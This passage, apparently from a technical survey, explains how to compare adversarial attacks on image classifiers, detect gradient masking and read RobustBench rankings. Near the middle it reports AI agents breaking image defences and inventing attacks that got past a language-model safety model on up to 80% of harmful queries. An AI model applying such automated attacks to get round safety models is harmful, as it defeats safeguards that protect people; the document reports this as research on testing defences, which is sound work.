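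Frank-Wolfe's step rule needs tuning, and tuning it on the final test images would favour whichever setting happened to suit them. One can instead tune on 1,000 of the 10,000 test images and compare the attacks on the other 9,000. Training images are a poor substitute because the models have already learned to resist attacks on them. Both attacks should get the same number of trial settings. Scionis and colleagues built their ensembles on 17 models and then tested them on 13 others. Average scores on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 points, so their choices carried over well to new models.

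The main comparison could use these settings for both attacks:

| Setting | Choice |
|---|---|
| Loss | Cross-entropy, then the whole test again with DLR |
| Starting points | The same five random points for each image |
| Length of each run | 100 gradients |
| Result kept | Any misclassified point, or else the one with the highest loss |
| Computation | At most 500 gradients per image, plus any extra forward passes |

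A random start affects the usual Frank-Wolfe attack only through its first gradient, so APGD should compute its first gradient at the same point.

Extra forward passes count too. Frank-Wolfe needs one to check its last point, and another if it tries the nearest corner of the allowed set. If an attack stops as soon as it fools the classifier on an image, the experimenter should report both the maximum number of passes and the number used. The difference can be large. AutoAttack stops this way, and its average number of passes per image ranged from 192 to 6,691 across the 13 models that Scionis and colleagues held back.

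The experimenter can repeat the test with 20 and with 500 gradients to see whether one attack is better in short runs and the other in long ones. APGD needs a new run for each length because its checkpoints depend on the planned number of steps. Frank-Wolfe with the step-size rule 2/(k + 2) takes the same steps whatever the planned length, so one long run also gives the results for all the shorter ones.

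If the attacks' results differ, changing one component at a time can show why. APGD's early updates are close to Frank-Wolfe steps, so a short series of intermediate attacks can lead from one attack to the other.

| Attack | Change from the previous row |
|---|---|
| Frank-Wolfe with γ = 2/(k + 2) | None (starting version) |
| Frank-Wolfe with γ = 0.75, using APGD's rule for halving and restarting from the best point | Step-size rule |
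| The same attack with APGD's momentum, followed by a clip | Momentum |
| APGD | Smaller sign steps instead of smaller moves towards a corner |

The Frank-Wolfe attack in the third row behaves the same as APGD until the first halving, if it copies APGD's first step. After that, the two attacks differ on pixels that are partway to the limit. For example, suppose a pixel is at 0.5ε, its gradient is positive, and we ignore momentum. APGD, with its step size now ε, moves the pixel to 0.875ε. The Frank-Wolfe attack, with γ now 0.375, moves it only to 0.69ε. Comparing the last two rows therefore tests whether Frank-Wolfe's slower approach to the limit weakens the attack.

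The basic Frank-Wolfe attack can be tested before its variants, since momentum and away steps brought no clear gain in the ℓ1 tests by Korotkova and Katrutsa, who suggest that these variants made the perturbations too sparse. That explanation may not hold under ℓ∞, where every step can change every pixel.

The experimenter should then repeat the main comparison using targeted DLR with nine target classes, because targeting can matter more than the optimiser. If Frank-Wolfe is stronger with untargeted cross-entropy but not with targeted DLR, it adds little to a full evaluation.

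### Overlap and statistical tests

Robust accuracy measured on a sample of images is uncertain because another sample would give a slightly different figure. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 60% accuracy, the standard error is 1.5 points on 1,000 images and 0.5 points on 10,000. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, which is 3 points on 1,000 images and 1 point on 10,000. Many differences between good attacks are smaller than that.

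However, two attacks tested on the same images share most of this uncertainty. If the sample happens to contain many easy images, both attacks benefit. Only the images on which they disagree reveal which is stronger, and McNemar's test uses just those. Let b be the number of images that only the first attack breaks and c the number that only the second breaks. The test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

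If the attacks are equally strong, b and c should be about equal, and the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

The following counts are invented to show the calculation for one model and 9,000 images. Images that the model misclassifies without any attack count as broken by both attacks.

| | Frank-Wolfe breaks | Frank-Wolfe fails |
|---|---|---|
| **APGD breaks** | 3,570 | 48 |
| **APGD fails** | 22 | 5,360 |

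Accuracy is 59.80% under APGD and 60.09% under Frank-Wolfe, a difference of 0.29 points. If the two figures came from separate sets of 9,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be 0.73 points, and the result would look like noise. McNemar's test gives

(48 − 22)² / (48 + 22) = 676 / 70 = 9.7

This is well above 3.84 and gives a p-value of about 0.002. The 95% confidence interval for APGD's lead is 0.11 to 0.47 points. In this invented case, APGD is almost certainly stronger on the model, but only slightly.

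With 1,000 images and similar rates, the counts might be 5 and 2. An exact version of the test is better for counts this small. Its p-value is the probability that seven fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly, which is 0.45. Even if the weaker attack broke no images that the stronger one missed, the stronger one would need to break at least six extra images for a p-value below 0.05, a difference of 0.6 percentage points on 1,000 images.

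Scionis and colleagues used 1,000 images per model. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack lowered accuracy more than their largest ensemble did on eight of the 13 held-back models, but on seven of those the difference was five images or fewer. A difference that small can't be significant under McNemar's exact test. The pattern across all 13 models is more informative, because the ensemble led on only one and tied on the other four.

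The same table of counts shows what Frank-Wolfe would add to an ensemble. In the invented example, it breaks 22 images that APGD misses, so using both attacks reduces accuracy from 59.80% to 59.56%. But using both also doubles the number of gradients, so the ensemble should be compared with APGD given ten restarts instead of five. If the five extra restarts also broke about 22 new images, adding Frank-Wolfe would be no better than giving APGD more restarts.

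McNemar's test covers only the uncertainty from the choice of images. Random starting points also affect the result, so the experimenter should repeat the comparison with several sets of them and report the range. Testing several models raises the chance of a false positive. If the two attacks were equally strong on all five models and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 23%. Using a threshold of 0.01 for each model lowers the chance of a false positive to about 5%.

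## Telling a robust model from a failed attack

If Frank-Wolfe and APGD both leave a model with 60% accuracy, the model may be robust, or both attacks may have failed for the same reason. The usual reason is gradient masking, where the model's gradients don't help an attacker find the adversarial examples that exist within the budget. Comparing the two attacks can't reveal this, so the experimenter needs other evidence.

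### How gradients become useless

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences from ICLR 2018. Seven relied on masked gradients, which the paper divides into shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the threat models of the papers that proposed the defences.

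Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Raising a value from 0.42 to 0.43 then changes nothing, so the computed gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues avoid this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it replaces the part that breaks the gradient with a similar smooth function. Rounding barely changes the image, so the identity function, whose derivative is 1, is close enough.

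Stochastic gradients come from defences that use randomness when they classify an image. One such defence switches off neurons at random, and its original evaluation used a single gradient step. A gradient from one random draw poorly reflects the network's average behaviour. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradients from ten draws at each step, a technique called expectation over transformation, and reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

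Random gradients would also leave a trace in the Frank-Wolfe distortion ratio. If the signs at every step were independent coin tosses, the corners would mostly cancel out, and the ratio would equal the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For 20 steps with the rule 2/(k + 2), this is

√(2 × 41 / (3 × 20 × 21)) = 0.26

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts measured ratios close to 1 on adversarially trained models. A low ratio on a model that seems robust is therefore a warning sign. (Ratios are low on undefended models too, but there the attack succeeds.)

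Vanishing or exploding gradients are typical of defences that process the image repeatedly before classifying it, because backpropagating through many stages can shrink or enlarge the gradient drastically. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to "purify" the image. BPDA avoids backpropagating through those stages, and it reduced the accuracy of a classifier protected by PixelDefend to 9%. Defense-GAN, the partly broken defence, works similarly, and the attack succeeded on 45% of its images.

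The two defences without masked gradients both used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy reported for either. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model kept 47% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031, and a model trained with a variant called cascade adversarial training kept 15% at 0.015. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as empirically robust, although the method scales poorly with model size and its robustness does not carry over to other threat models. Adversarial training can also mask gradients if the training attack is too weak, as in catastrophic overfitting.

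### Accuracy as the budget grows

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) lists checks that can expose a failed attack. Each one compares the results with something that must be true of an ideal attack. An attack that fails a check is therefore flawed, but one that passes may be flawed too. The paper calls its list "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation.

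At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey. The classifier gives that grey image only one label, so at most 10% of the CIFAR-10 test images, which are evenly divided among ten classes, can still be classified correctly. At a budget of 1, an attacker can turn any image into any other, so accuracy must fall to zero. An attack that leaves accuracy above these limits has missed adversarial examples. Accuracy should also never rise with the budget, because every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255.

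*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) ran this check on six published robust models, using APGD with no limit on the perturbation and ten images per model. The attack failed on all ten images for one model and on two to five for each of the others. The paper concludes that all six evaluations are unreliable.

The failures show that the attack has a weakness, but not how far off the measured accuracy at 8/255 is. Carmon and colleagues' WideResNet was one of the six models, yet later attacks have lowered its accuracy at that budget only slightly below AutoAttack's figure.

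The large budget itself may even be causing the failures. If the budget covers the whole pixel range, APGD's large first step turns almost every colour value into 0 or 1, and the gradient at that extreme image may be useless. A Frank-Wolfe attack has the same problem because its first step goes all the way to a corner. Raising the budget gradually and starting each run from the previous run's perturbation would show whether this is the cause.

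An attack that succeeds with a large budget can still fail at 8/255 because gradients are masked rather than because the model is robust. If a defence masks gradients only close to the original image, the large-budget attack can jump over that region, while the same attack at 8/255 stays inside it.

### Accuracy as the attack runs longer

Running an attack for more steps should never lower its success rate. If FGSM fools the model on more images than PGD does, or an attack succeeds on fewer images with 100 steps than with 20, the longer attack is probably stuck or has a bad step size. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to check that the success rate no longer rises. They say white-box attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge in under 1,000 steps.

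An attack with too few steps can make a defence that fails completely look robust. Pang and colleagues used ten steps of PGD to evaluate a defence based on diverse ensembles. Pintor and colleagues measured 48% accuracy with those settings and 0% with 100 steps.

An attack's success rate can stop rising before the attack finds the worst perturbation. On Atzmon and colleagues' model, where almost every gradient entry is zero, PGD with cross-entropy would make little progress no matter how long it ran.

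An attack can also find an adversarial example and then fail to return it. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four popular libraries returned the last point, even when an earlier point had fooled the model and the last one did not. On a defence that randomly transforms its input, this happened for 33% of the images. Running the attack for more steps can then make the model look more robust. Keeping the best point found fixes this for both PGD and Frank-Wolfe.

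### Attacks that use no gradients

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so gradient-based attacks should fool the classifier on at least as many images as gradient-free ones. If they don't, the gradients may be masked. Athalye and colleagues suggest a crude version of this check, which is to try 100,000 random points within the perturbation budget around an image on which the gradient attack failed. None of those points should be adversarial.

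The check would have exposed thermometer encoding, one of the ICLR 2018 defences. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Small changes to the value usually leave the row unchanged, which shatters the gradients. The original paper combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack designed for it. But adversarial examples made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce it to 30%, below the 47% of Mądry and colleagues' model without the encoding.

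A gradient-free attack can also beat a gradient-based one on a model that is largely robust. For example, Square Attack beat PGD on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, but the model still kept almost 89% accuracy. The useful next step is then to look at the images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeded.

A gradient attack may also beat a gradient-free attack only because the gradient-free attack is weak. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that gradient-free attacks did poorly on randomised models. Both attacks can fail on such a model while the gradient attack still does better, as it normally would. Transferring adversarial examples from a similar undefended model adds a test that doesn't use the defence's gradients.

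### Loss along the attack's path

The loss should rise during the attack and then level off. Pintor and colleagues turn this into a number by tracking the best loss found so far. In the convention where the attacker maximises the loss, their measure for a run of n steps is

D = (best loss after n steps − best loss after n − 10 steps) / (total rise in the best loss)

An attack run is treated as unfinished if D, the share of the total rise in the best loss that comes from the last steps, is at least 1%. For example, if the best loss rises from 0.2 to 2.2 and the last ten steps contribute 0.05 of that rise, D is 0.05/2 = 2.5%, so the attack needs more steps or a different step size.

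An attack that gets stuck early also has a D of zero and passes. Pintor and colleagues therefore first check that the gradient is not zero and that the loss is stable near the image. To test stability, they sample 100 points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 of it and raise a warning if the loss differs from its original value by at least 10% on average.

They tested their indicators on seven defences, with 100 test images each. The table compares each defence's accuracy under three attacks: one like the attack in the defence's original paper, the better of two APGD attacks (one with cross-entropy, one with DLR), and one they repaired by following the indicators.

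| Defence | Main problem | Original attack | Better APGD attack | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradients vanish numerically | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Gradients are noisy | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Gradients are random | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Too few steps | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Steps are too small | 77% | 3% | 1% |
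| JPEG compression | Attack ignores the compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Attack does not converge | 75% | 2% | 3% |

APGD was enough for four of the seven defences if the experimenter tried both losses. With cross-entropy alone, it left defensive distillation at 99% accuracy. The other three defences contain random or non-smooth components, and APGD left them with far more accuracy than the repaired attacks did. PGD triggered none of the indicators on an undefended WideResNet, which had 0% accuracy, or on an adversarially trained model, which had 48%.

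### A defence that passed the checks

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, ran three of these checks on their defence, A3, a small module that rescales a network's internal activations. They combine it with adversarial training. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, accuracy fell as they raised the number of PGD steps from 1 to 200 and the budget from 2/255 to 64/255. Square Attack was weaker than the three gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack. They take these results as evidence that A3 does not rely on masked gradients.

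Their other results suggest that PGD is nevertheless a much weaker attack on A3 than on the original network. For the middle row of the table, they trained the network with the module and then switched it off for testing.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini-Wagner loss, 30 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 85.04% | 47.51% | 48.19% | 44.28% |
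| Trained with A3, module off | 85.11% | 48.87% | 51.62% | 46.72% |
| Trained with A3, module on | 84.37% | 57.01% | 52.33% | 47.28% |

A3 improved accuracy by 9.5 points under PGD but by only 3.0 under AutoAttack. Switching on its module in the trained network added 8.1 points under PGD and 0.6 under AutoAttack. Most of the gain under AutoAttack therefore comes from the training, and the active module mainly makes PGD less effective. The module selects channels with a nearly binary mask, which could weaken the gradient that PGD follows.

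The checks did not reveal this because they test only whether PGD behaves sensibly on one model. PGD can improve steadily with more steps and still miss many adversarial examples. On the network with A3, an attack using the Carlini-Wagner loss took less than a third as many steps as PGD and broke 4.7 percentage points more of the images. Another simple test would be to create adversarial examples with the module off and then try them with it on. If they broke images that AutoAttack had failed to break, even the 47.28% would be too high.

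A Frank-Wolfe attack with cross-entropy could have the same problem as PGD. If it beat PGD on a model like this, that would be weak evidence that it also beats PGD on models with more reliable gradients.

### Attacks designed for one defence

AutoAttack attacks every model in the same way, whereas an adaptive attack exploits how a particular defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen defences from major conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them, even though almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

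Their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, and mostly consisted of ordinary gradient steps on a better loss. A defence with many parts often depends on one or two of them, so an attack can concentrate on those. If the defence detects adversarial examples from the network's internal activations, the attacker can choose a normal image from another class and perturb the original until its activations match those of the normal image, which leaves little difference to detect.

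An attack can also fail because of its loss, even with a perfect optimiser. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss inconsistent if a higher value does not always mean a stronger attack, so maximising it could produce an image that the model still classifies correctly. They also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak.

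These results suggest that the choice between Frank-Wolfe and PGD is only one part of designing a strong attack. Tramèr and colleagues describe six strategies, one of which is to try a different optimiser. The others concern the loss, the parts of the defence to attack, and the training. Athalye and colleagues also considered the exact optimiser far less important than using an iterative one.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Language-model agents that write and run code have since made that conclusion doubtful. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified defences written as teaching exercises. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to produce adversarial examples within the budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below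 half its clean accuracy.

In the version of March 2025, the best agent on real code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences. Its progress through the task shows where it failed:

- It got 31 defences to run in a usable form.
- It obtained gradients for 22 of them.
- A single FGSM step worked on 13.
- A full multi-step attack worked on 11.

When the gradients existed but pointed in useless directions, the agent never found the right correction. It also broke none of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, but those failures were ordinary programming problems, because it kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

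The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that an ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the exercises. Coding agents have improved considerably since 2025, so these figures are probably too low for current systems.

Agents have also begun to invent attack algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), they developed white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. On one safety model, the new attacks succeeded on up to 80% of harmful test queries, compared with at most 50% for the older algorithms. The paper argues that every defence should face this kind of automated search as a minimum. Language model defences clearly need stronger testing, since *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and co-authors, 2025) bypassed 12 recent ones, most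 of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. It is not yet known whether agents would also find better attacks on adversarially trained image classifiers. Gradient-based attacks can already use these models' gradients, so there may be less for an agent to fix.

### What a perfect attack could still gain

An attack with no obvious failures may still miss some adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues found similar final losses across their 100,000 PGD restarts, and took this as evidence that other first-order attacks would find little that PGD misses. They accepted that isolated perturbations with a much higher loss might exist, but expected them to be very hard for gradient methods to find. They compared this with cryptography, where a system can be secure in practice if breaking it would take too much computation.

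The number of restarts makes the evidence fairly strong for the images tested. If one random start in 33,000 led to a much higher loss, 100,000 independent starts would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such start. But the experiment covered only a few images and one loss function, and starting points chosen differently might give different results.

Later attacks support a narrow version of the argument. On the four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein studied in detail, APGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points more than PGD, so PGD had apparently come close to the highest cross-entropy that a gradient method could find. There is less support for the broader claim that PGD is nearly the strongest first-order attack. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 3.4 points more than PGD, mostly through first-order attacks with targeted losses.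 Comparing restarts of PGD could not have revealed this, because every restart used the same loss.

Only a verifier can show how far an attack is from perfect. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used one to find the smallest perturbation that fools a small MNIST network. Adversarial training increased this distance by a factor of 4.2, so the gain in robustness on the tested images could not have come from a failed attack.

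The results of Tjeng and colleagues and of Melis and colleagues show how much further a perfect attack could lower accuracy on four models. The last column gives the true gap for the MNIST rows, which compare accuracy under PGD with exact robust accuracy. For the CIFAR-10 rows, it gives only an upper limit on the gap, because those rows compare accuracy under AutoAttack with certified accuracy.

| Model and ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy under attack | Exact or certified accuracy | Possible further gain |
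|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained for provable robustness, 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 points |
| MNIST, trained for provable robustness, 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 points |
| CIFAR-10, trained for verification, 8/255 | 36.69% | 35.84% | At most 0.85 points |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, 8/255 | 41.99% | About 0% | At most 41.99 points |

At the largest MNIST budget, about one in six of the images that survived PGD did have an adversarial example, and a stronger attack might have found many of these. On the CIFAR-10 network trained for verification, AutoAttack was almost perfect, since no attack, first-order or not, could have broken more than 85 additional images out of 10,000.

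The evidence doesn't show that AutoAttack is equally close to perfect on ordinary adversarially trained networks. A verifier has to consider both states of every unit that the perturbation could switch on or off. In the worst case, each such unit doubles the number of cases, so 30 of them give about a billion. Training for verification tends to keep the number of these units small, and it may also make the network's loss easier for an attack to maximise. The same training that made the proof possible could therefore have caused the small gap on that network.

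The verifier ran out of time on the adversarially trained network, so the range of possible robust accuracies for that network is almost as wide as before. Agreement between several strong attacks is informal evidence for a narrower range. AutoAttack and Adaptive Auto Attack differ by only 0.11 points on Carmon's WideResNet, but both rely mainly on gradients and could miss adversarial examples for the same images.

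Carlini and colleagues point out that even a successful proof applies only to the images the verifier checked, not to any others the classifier would receive in use.

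## From attack results to leaderboards and robustness claims

Readers often encounter attack results as RobustBench rankings, which papers cite as evidence that a defence works. But these rankings are based on upper bounds on robust accuracy, so a stronger attack can change the order.

### How RobustBench ranks models

Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers that standard attacks can test reliably. A model must meet three conditions:

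- Its gradients with respect to the image are generally not zero. A model that rounds the colour values first would fail this condition.
- It gives the same output every time for the same image. If the output is random, an image can be classified correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so robust accuracy needs a different definition.
- It doesn't run an optimisation loop while classifying, because backpropagating through one is very difficult or extremely slow.

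Defences that break these conditions are often harder to attack with gradients but not much more robust. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions may bias the leaderboard, and plan to relax them if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded defences.

A submission also needs a public paper and the model's weights, so that the maintainers can run AutoAttack themselves. They may temporarily list a model without weights as unverified if its developers have run AutoAttack on it.

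AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, each on the images the model still classifies correctly after the previous ones. Square Attack, the only one that doesn't use gradients, runs last. If it lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points, AutoAttack warns that the overall result may be unreliable, and RobustBench flags the entry. Croce and colleagues added this warning because Square Attack was far stronger than the gradient attacks on Xiao and colleagues' k-Winners-Take-All model.

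RobustBench reports each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest from any evaluation the maintainers have included. It ranks models by the second figure. In April 2026, the two figures differed for 16 of the 98 defences in its CIFAR-10 table for ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. For 11 of the 16, the difference was at most 0.13 points, and the lower figure came from the defence's original paper, which had added another attack to AutoAttack. The other five differences were larger.

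| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known | Source of the lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | APGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | AutoAttack and adversarial examples from another network |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | APGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with BPDA |
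| MixedNUTS | 70.08% | 69.71% | Adaptive Auto Attack |

All five add unusual components to a network or combine several networks. AutoAttack's figures have held up much better on ordinary adversarially trained networks, although outside researchers may not have tested all of those as thoroughly.

The "best known" column is also incomplete. It still gives 59.53% for Carmon's WideResNet, even though Liu, Cheng and colleagues reported 59.42% with Adaptive Auto Attack in 2022. Anyone who claims a new lowest figure should check the literature as well as the leaderboard.

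### The top of the CIFAR-10 table

These were the first five entries in April 2026:

| Rank | Model | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bartoldson et al., WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | MeanSparse, added to the model above | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | Bartoldson et al., WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 4 | Peng et al., RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
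| 5 | Wang et al., WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |

The package page that Croce and colleagues maintain had the same order in May 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed Bartoldson's model first in June. However, the newest papers in the table are from 2024, and as of August 2025 the RobustBench code had last been updated on 31 March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The table may therefore be missing stronger models from 2025 and 2026, so it is safer to call Bartoldson's model first on RobustBench than the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier.

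Leaderboard entries differ in network size and training data as well as training method, so we can't conclude from a high rank alone that a method is better. One 2021 paper has three entries, all trained with 100 million synthetic images. Their robust accuracies are 66.10% for a WideResNet-70-16, 63.38% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 58.50% for a much smaller ResNet-18. The top-ranked model used 300 million synthetic images, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* puts its training at more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

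### Why MeanSparse fell below its base model

MeanSparse adds an operator at the activation functions of an adversarially trained network. The operator removes small deviations of a feature from its average value. If a feature averages 2.0 and the operator removes deviations of up to 0.3, every value from 1.7 to 2.3 becomes 2.0. This is meant to discard much of an adversarial perturbation while hardly affecting clean accuracy.

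Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse appeared to set a new record of 75.28%. RobustBench lists 73.10%, which it attributes to "APGD (both versions) with BPDA". BPDA, described earlier, replaces a misleading gradient with that of a similar smooth function. The figure dropped in the same way for two other networks, one of them listed in RobustBench's table for CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

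| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Apparent gains of 1.0 to 2.1 points became losses of 0.4 to 2.1 points. The notes don't explain why BPDA helped, but the operator's design suggests a reason. Its output is constant between 1.7 and 2.3 in the example, so its gradient there is zero. An ordinary gradient attack therefore gets no signal through that feature, but BPDA can restore it.

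The figures remove the evidence that MeanSparse made the networks more robust, but they don't prove that it made them less robust, because both the "without" and "best known" columns are upper bounds.

RobustBench didn't flag any of the three MeanSparse entries. Its flag depends on Square Attack finding adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed, so it doesn't help when Square Attack misses them too.

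Another test for defences of this kind is to attack the original network and try the same perturbed images on the modified one. For example, Stable Neural ODE was built on a network with 66.56% robust accuracy and kept 71.28% under AutoAttack. Adding APGD examples made on the original network lowered that to 64.20%.

Papers still report the higher AutoAttack figures. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much clean accuracy robust models give up, reports 44.78% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, which matches the AutoAttack figure for MeanSparse. The number is correct as an AutoAttack result, but it is 2.5 points above the best known estimate of that model's robust accuracy.

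### What a Frank-Wolfe attack would have to show

Because RobustBench accepts combined results, a Frank-Wolfe attack could change a model's entry without being stronger than AutoAttack overall. It would only need to break some images that AutoAttack did not, within the same perturbation budget.

An attack can lower a model's best-known robust accuracy by causing it to misclassify just a few more images. MALT, an attack from 2024, lowered this figure for two CIFAR-100 models, from 42.67% to 42.66% and from 38.83% to 38.77%. With 10,000 test images, those drops correspond to one image and six images. A Frank-Wolfe attack that did the same would improve the bound on that model's robust accuracy, but a gain this small could also come from a few more restarts of APGD.

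Croce and colleagues say they will replace AutoAttack as the standard if a new attack is standardised, has no parameters to tune, and consistently outperforms AutoAttack on a wide set of models with similar compute. A Frank-Wolfe attack would therefore need its step rule, loss, target classes and number of iterations to be fixed in advance and used on every model.

A plain Frank-Wolfe attack is unlikely to meet this standard, because indirect evidence suggests it is slightly weaker than APGD, which is only one part of AutoAttack. A more realistic candidate would be an ensemble that gives Frank-Wolfe some of the computation AutoAttack now gives to another component. Its developers would have to show that the ensemble beats AutoAttack on models they had not used to design it.

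Strong results may not be enough to change the standard. Adaptive Auto Attack is slightly stronger than AutoAttack and needs far fewer gradients, yet RobustBench still uses AutoAttack. In June 2026, Gonçalves and colleagues wrote that AutoAttack was widely considered the most reliable evaluation. One practical reason to keep it may be that a new standard would require re-evaluating all the old models.

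Testing a new attack on only one famous model would not be convincing. Croce and colleagues note that the top attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model differed by only 0.03 and 0.04 percentage points, or three and four images. Researchers have attacked that model so often that a new method may be overfitted to it.

### How shortcuts change the figures

Running the full AutoAttack on a large network takes a lot of computation, so some papers use a reduced version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* adds a new final classifier to existing robust models. It shortens the attacks and leaves out FAB, citing Bartoldson's code as a precedent, and also tests only a quarter of the CIFAR images.

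The paper's results for the original models, before it added its classifier, allow a direct comparison with the best-known figures:

| Original model | Reduced attack | RobustBench | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson et al. | 74.1% | 73.71% | +0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Wang et al. | 71.3% | 70.69% | +0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Cui et al. | 67.7% | 67.73% | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Jia et al. | 58.0% | 57.61% | +0.4 |
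| CIFAR-100, Wang et al. | 42.7% | 42.66% | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100, Cui et al. | 38.6% | 39.18% | −0.6 |
| CIFAR-100, Jia et al. | 31.5% | 31.91% | −0.4 |

The inflation appears on three of the four CIFAR-10 models but on none of the CIFAR-100 models. The choice of images may explain the difference. The CIFAR-100 sample was apparently harder than average, since the models' clean accuracies on it were 0.8 to 1.6 points lower than their RobustBench figures. A harder sample could have hidden the effect of the weaker attack. With 2,500 of the 10,000 images, the standard error from sampling alone is about 0.8 points, so these results can't show how much the shortcuts matter for any one model.

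With the new classifier, the accuracy of Bartoldson's model under the paper's own attack rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, a gain of 2.3 points. Using the leaderboard's 73.71% as the baseline would overstate the gain as 2.7 points, because that figure was not measured under the same attack. The new classifier also lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%.

Even the 2.3-point gain needs more testing. The classifier makes an abrupt choice of class partway through its calculation, which gives misleading gradients. To get around this, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* attacks two easier versions of the model and then tries the resulting images on the real one. It also runs Square Attack. These are sensible precautions, but MeanSparse lost a gain of similar size under a better-suited gradient attack.

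Another shortcut is to replace AutoAttack with a collection of older attacks. Gonçalves and colleagues report results for both, counting an image as robust to the collection only if it survives FGSM, two lengths of PGD and an attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, their A3 defence gained 4.99 points under this collection, about two more than under AutoAttack. Adding more attacks doesn't solve the problem if they all have similar weaknesses.

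Accuracy measured on a very small sample can be too high or too low. In a demonstration on the RobustBench package page, an attack with only two APGD components left Carmon's model with 52% accuracy on 50 images, while the full AutoAttack left it with 59.53% on the whole test set. The weaker attack produced the lower figure because those 50 images happened to be unfavourable to the model. With a sample that small, the standard error is about seven points.

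### Is the benchmark realistic?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack at 8/255 changes images so much that a simple detector can catch them. They say the benchmark therefore overstates the practical danger and could hold back useful defences.

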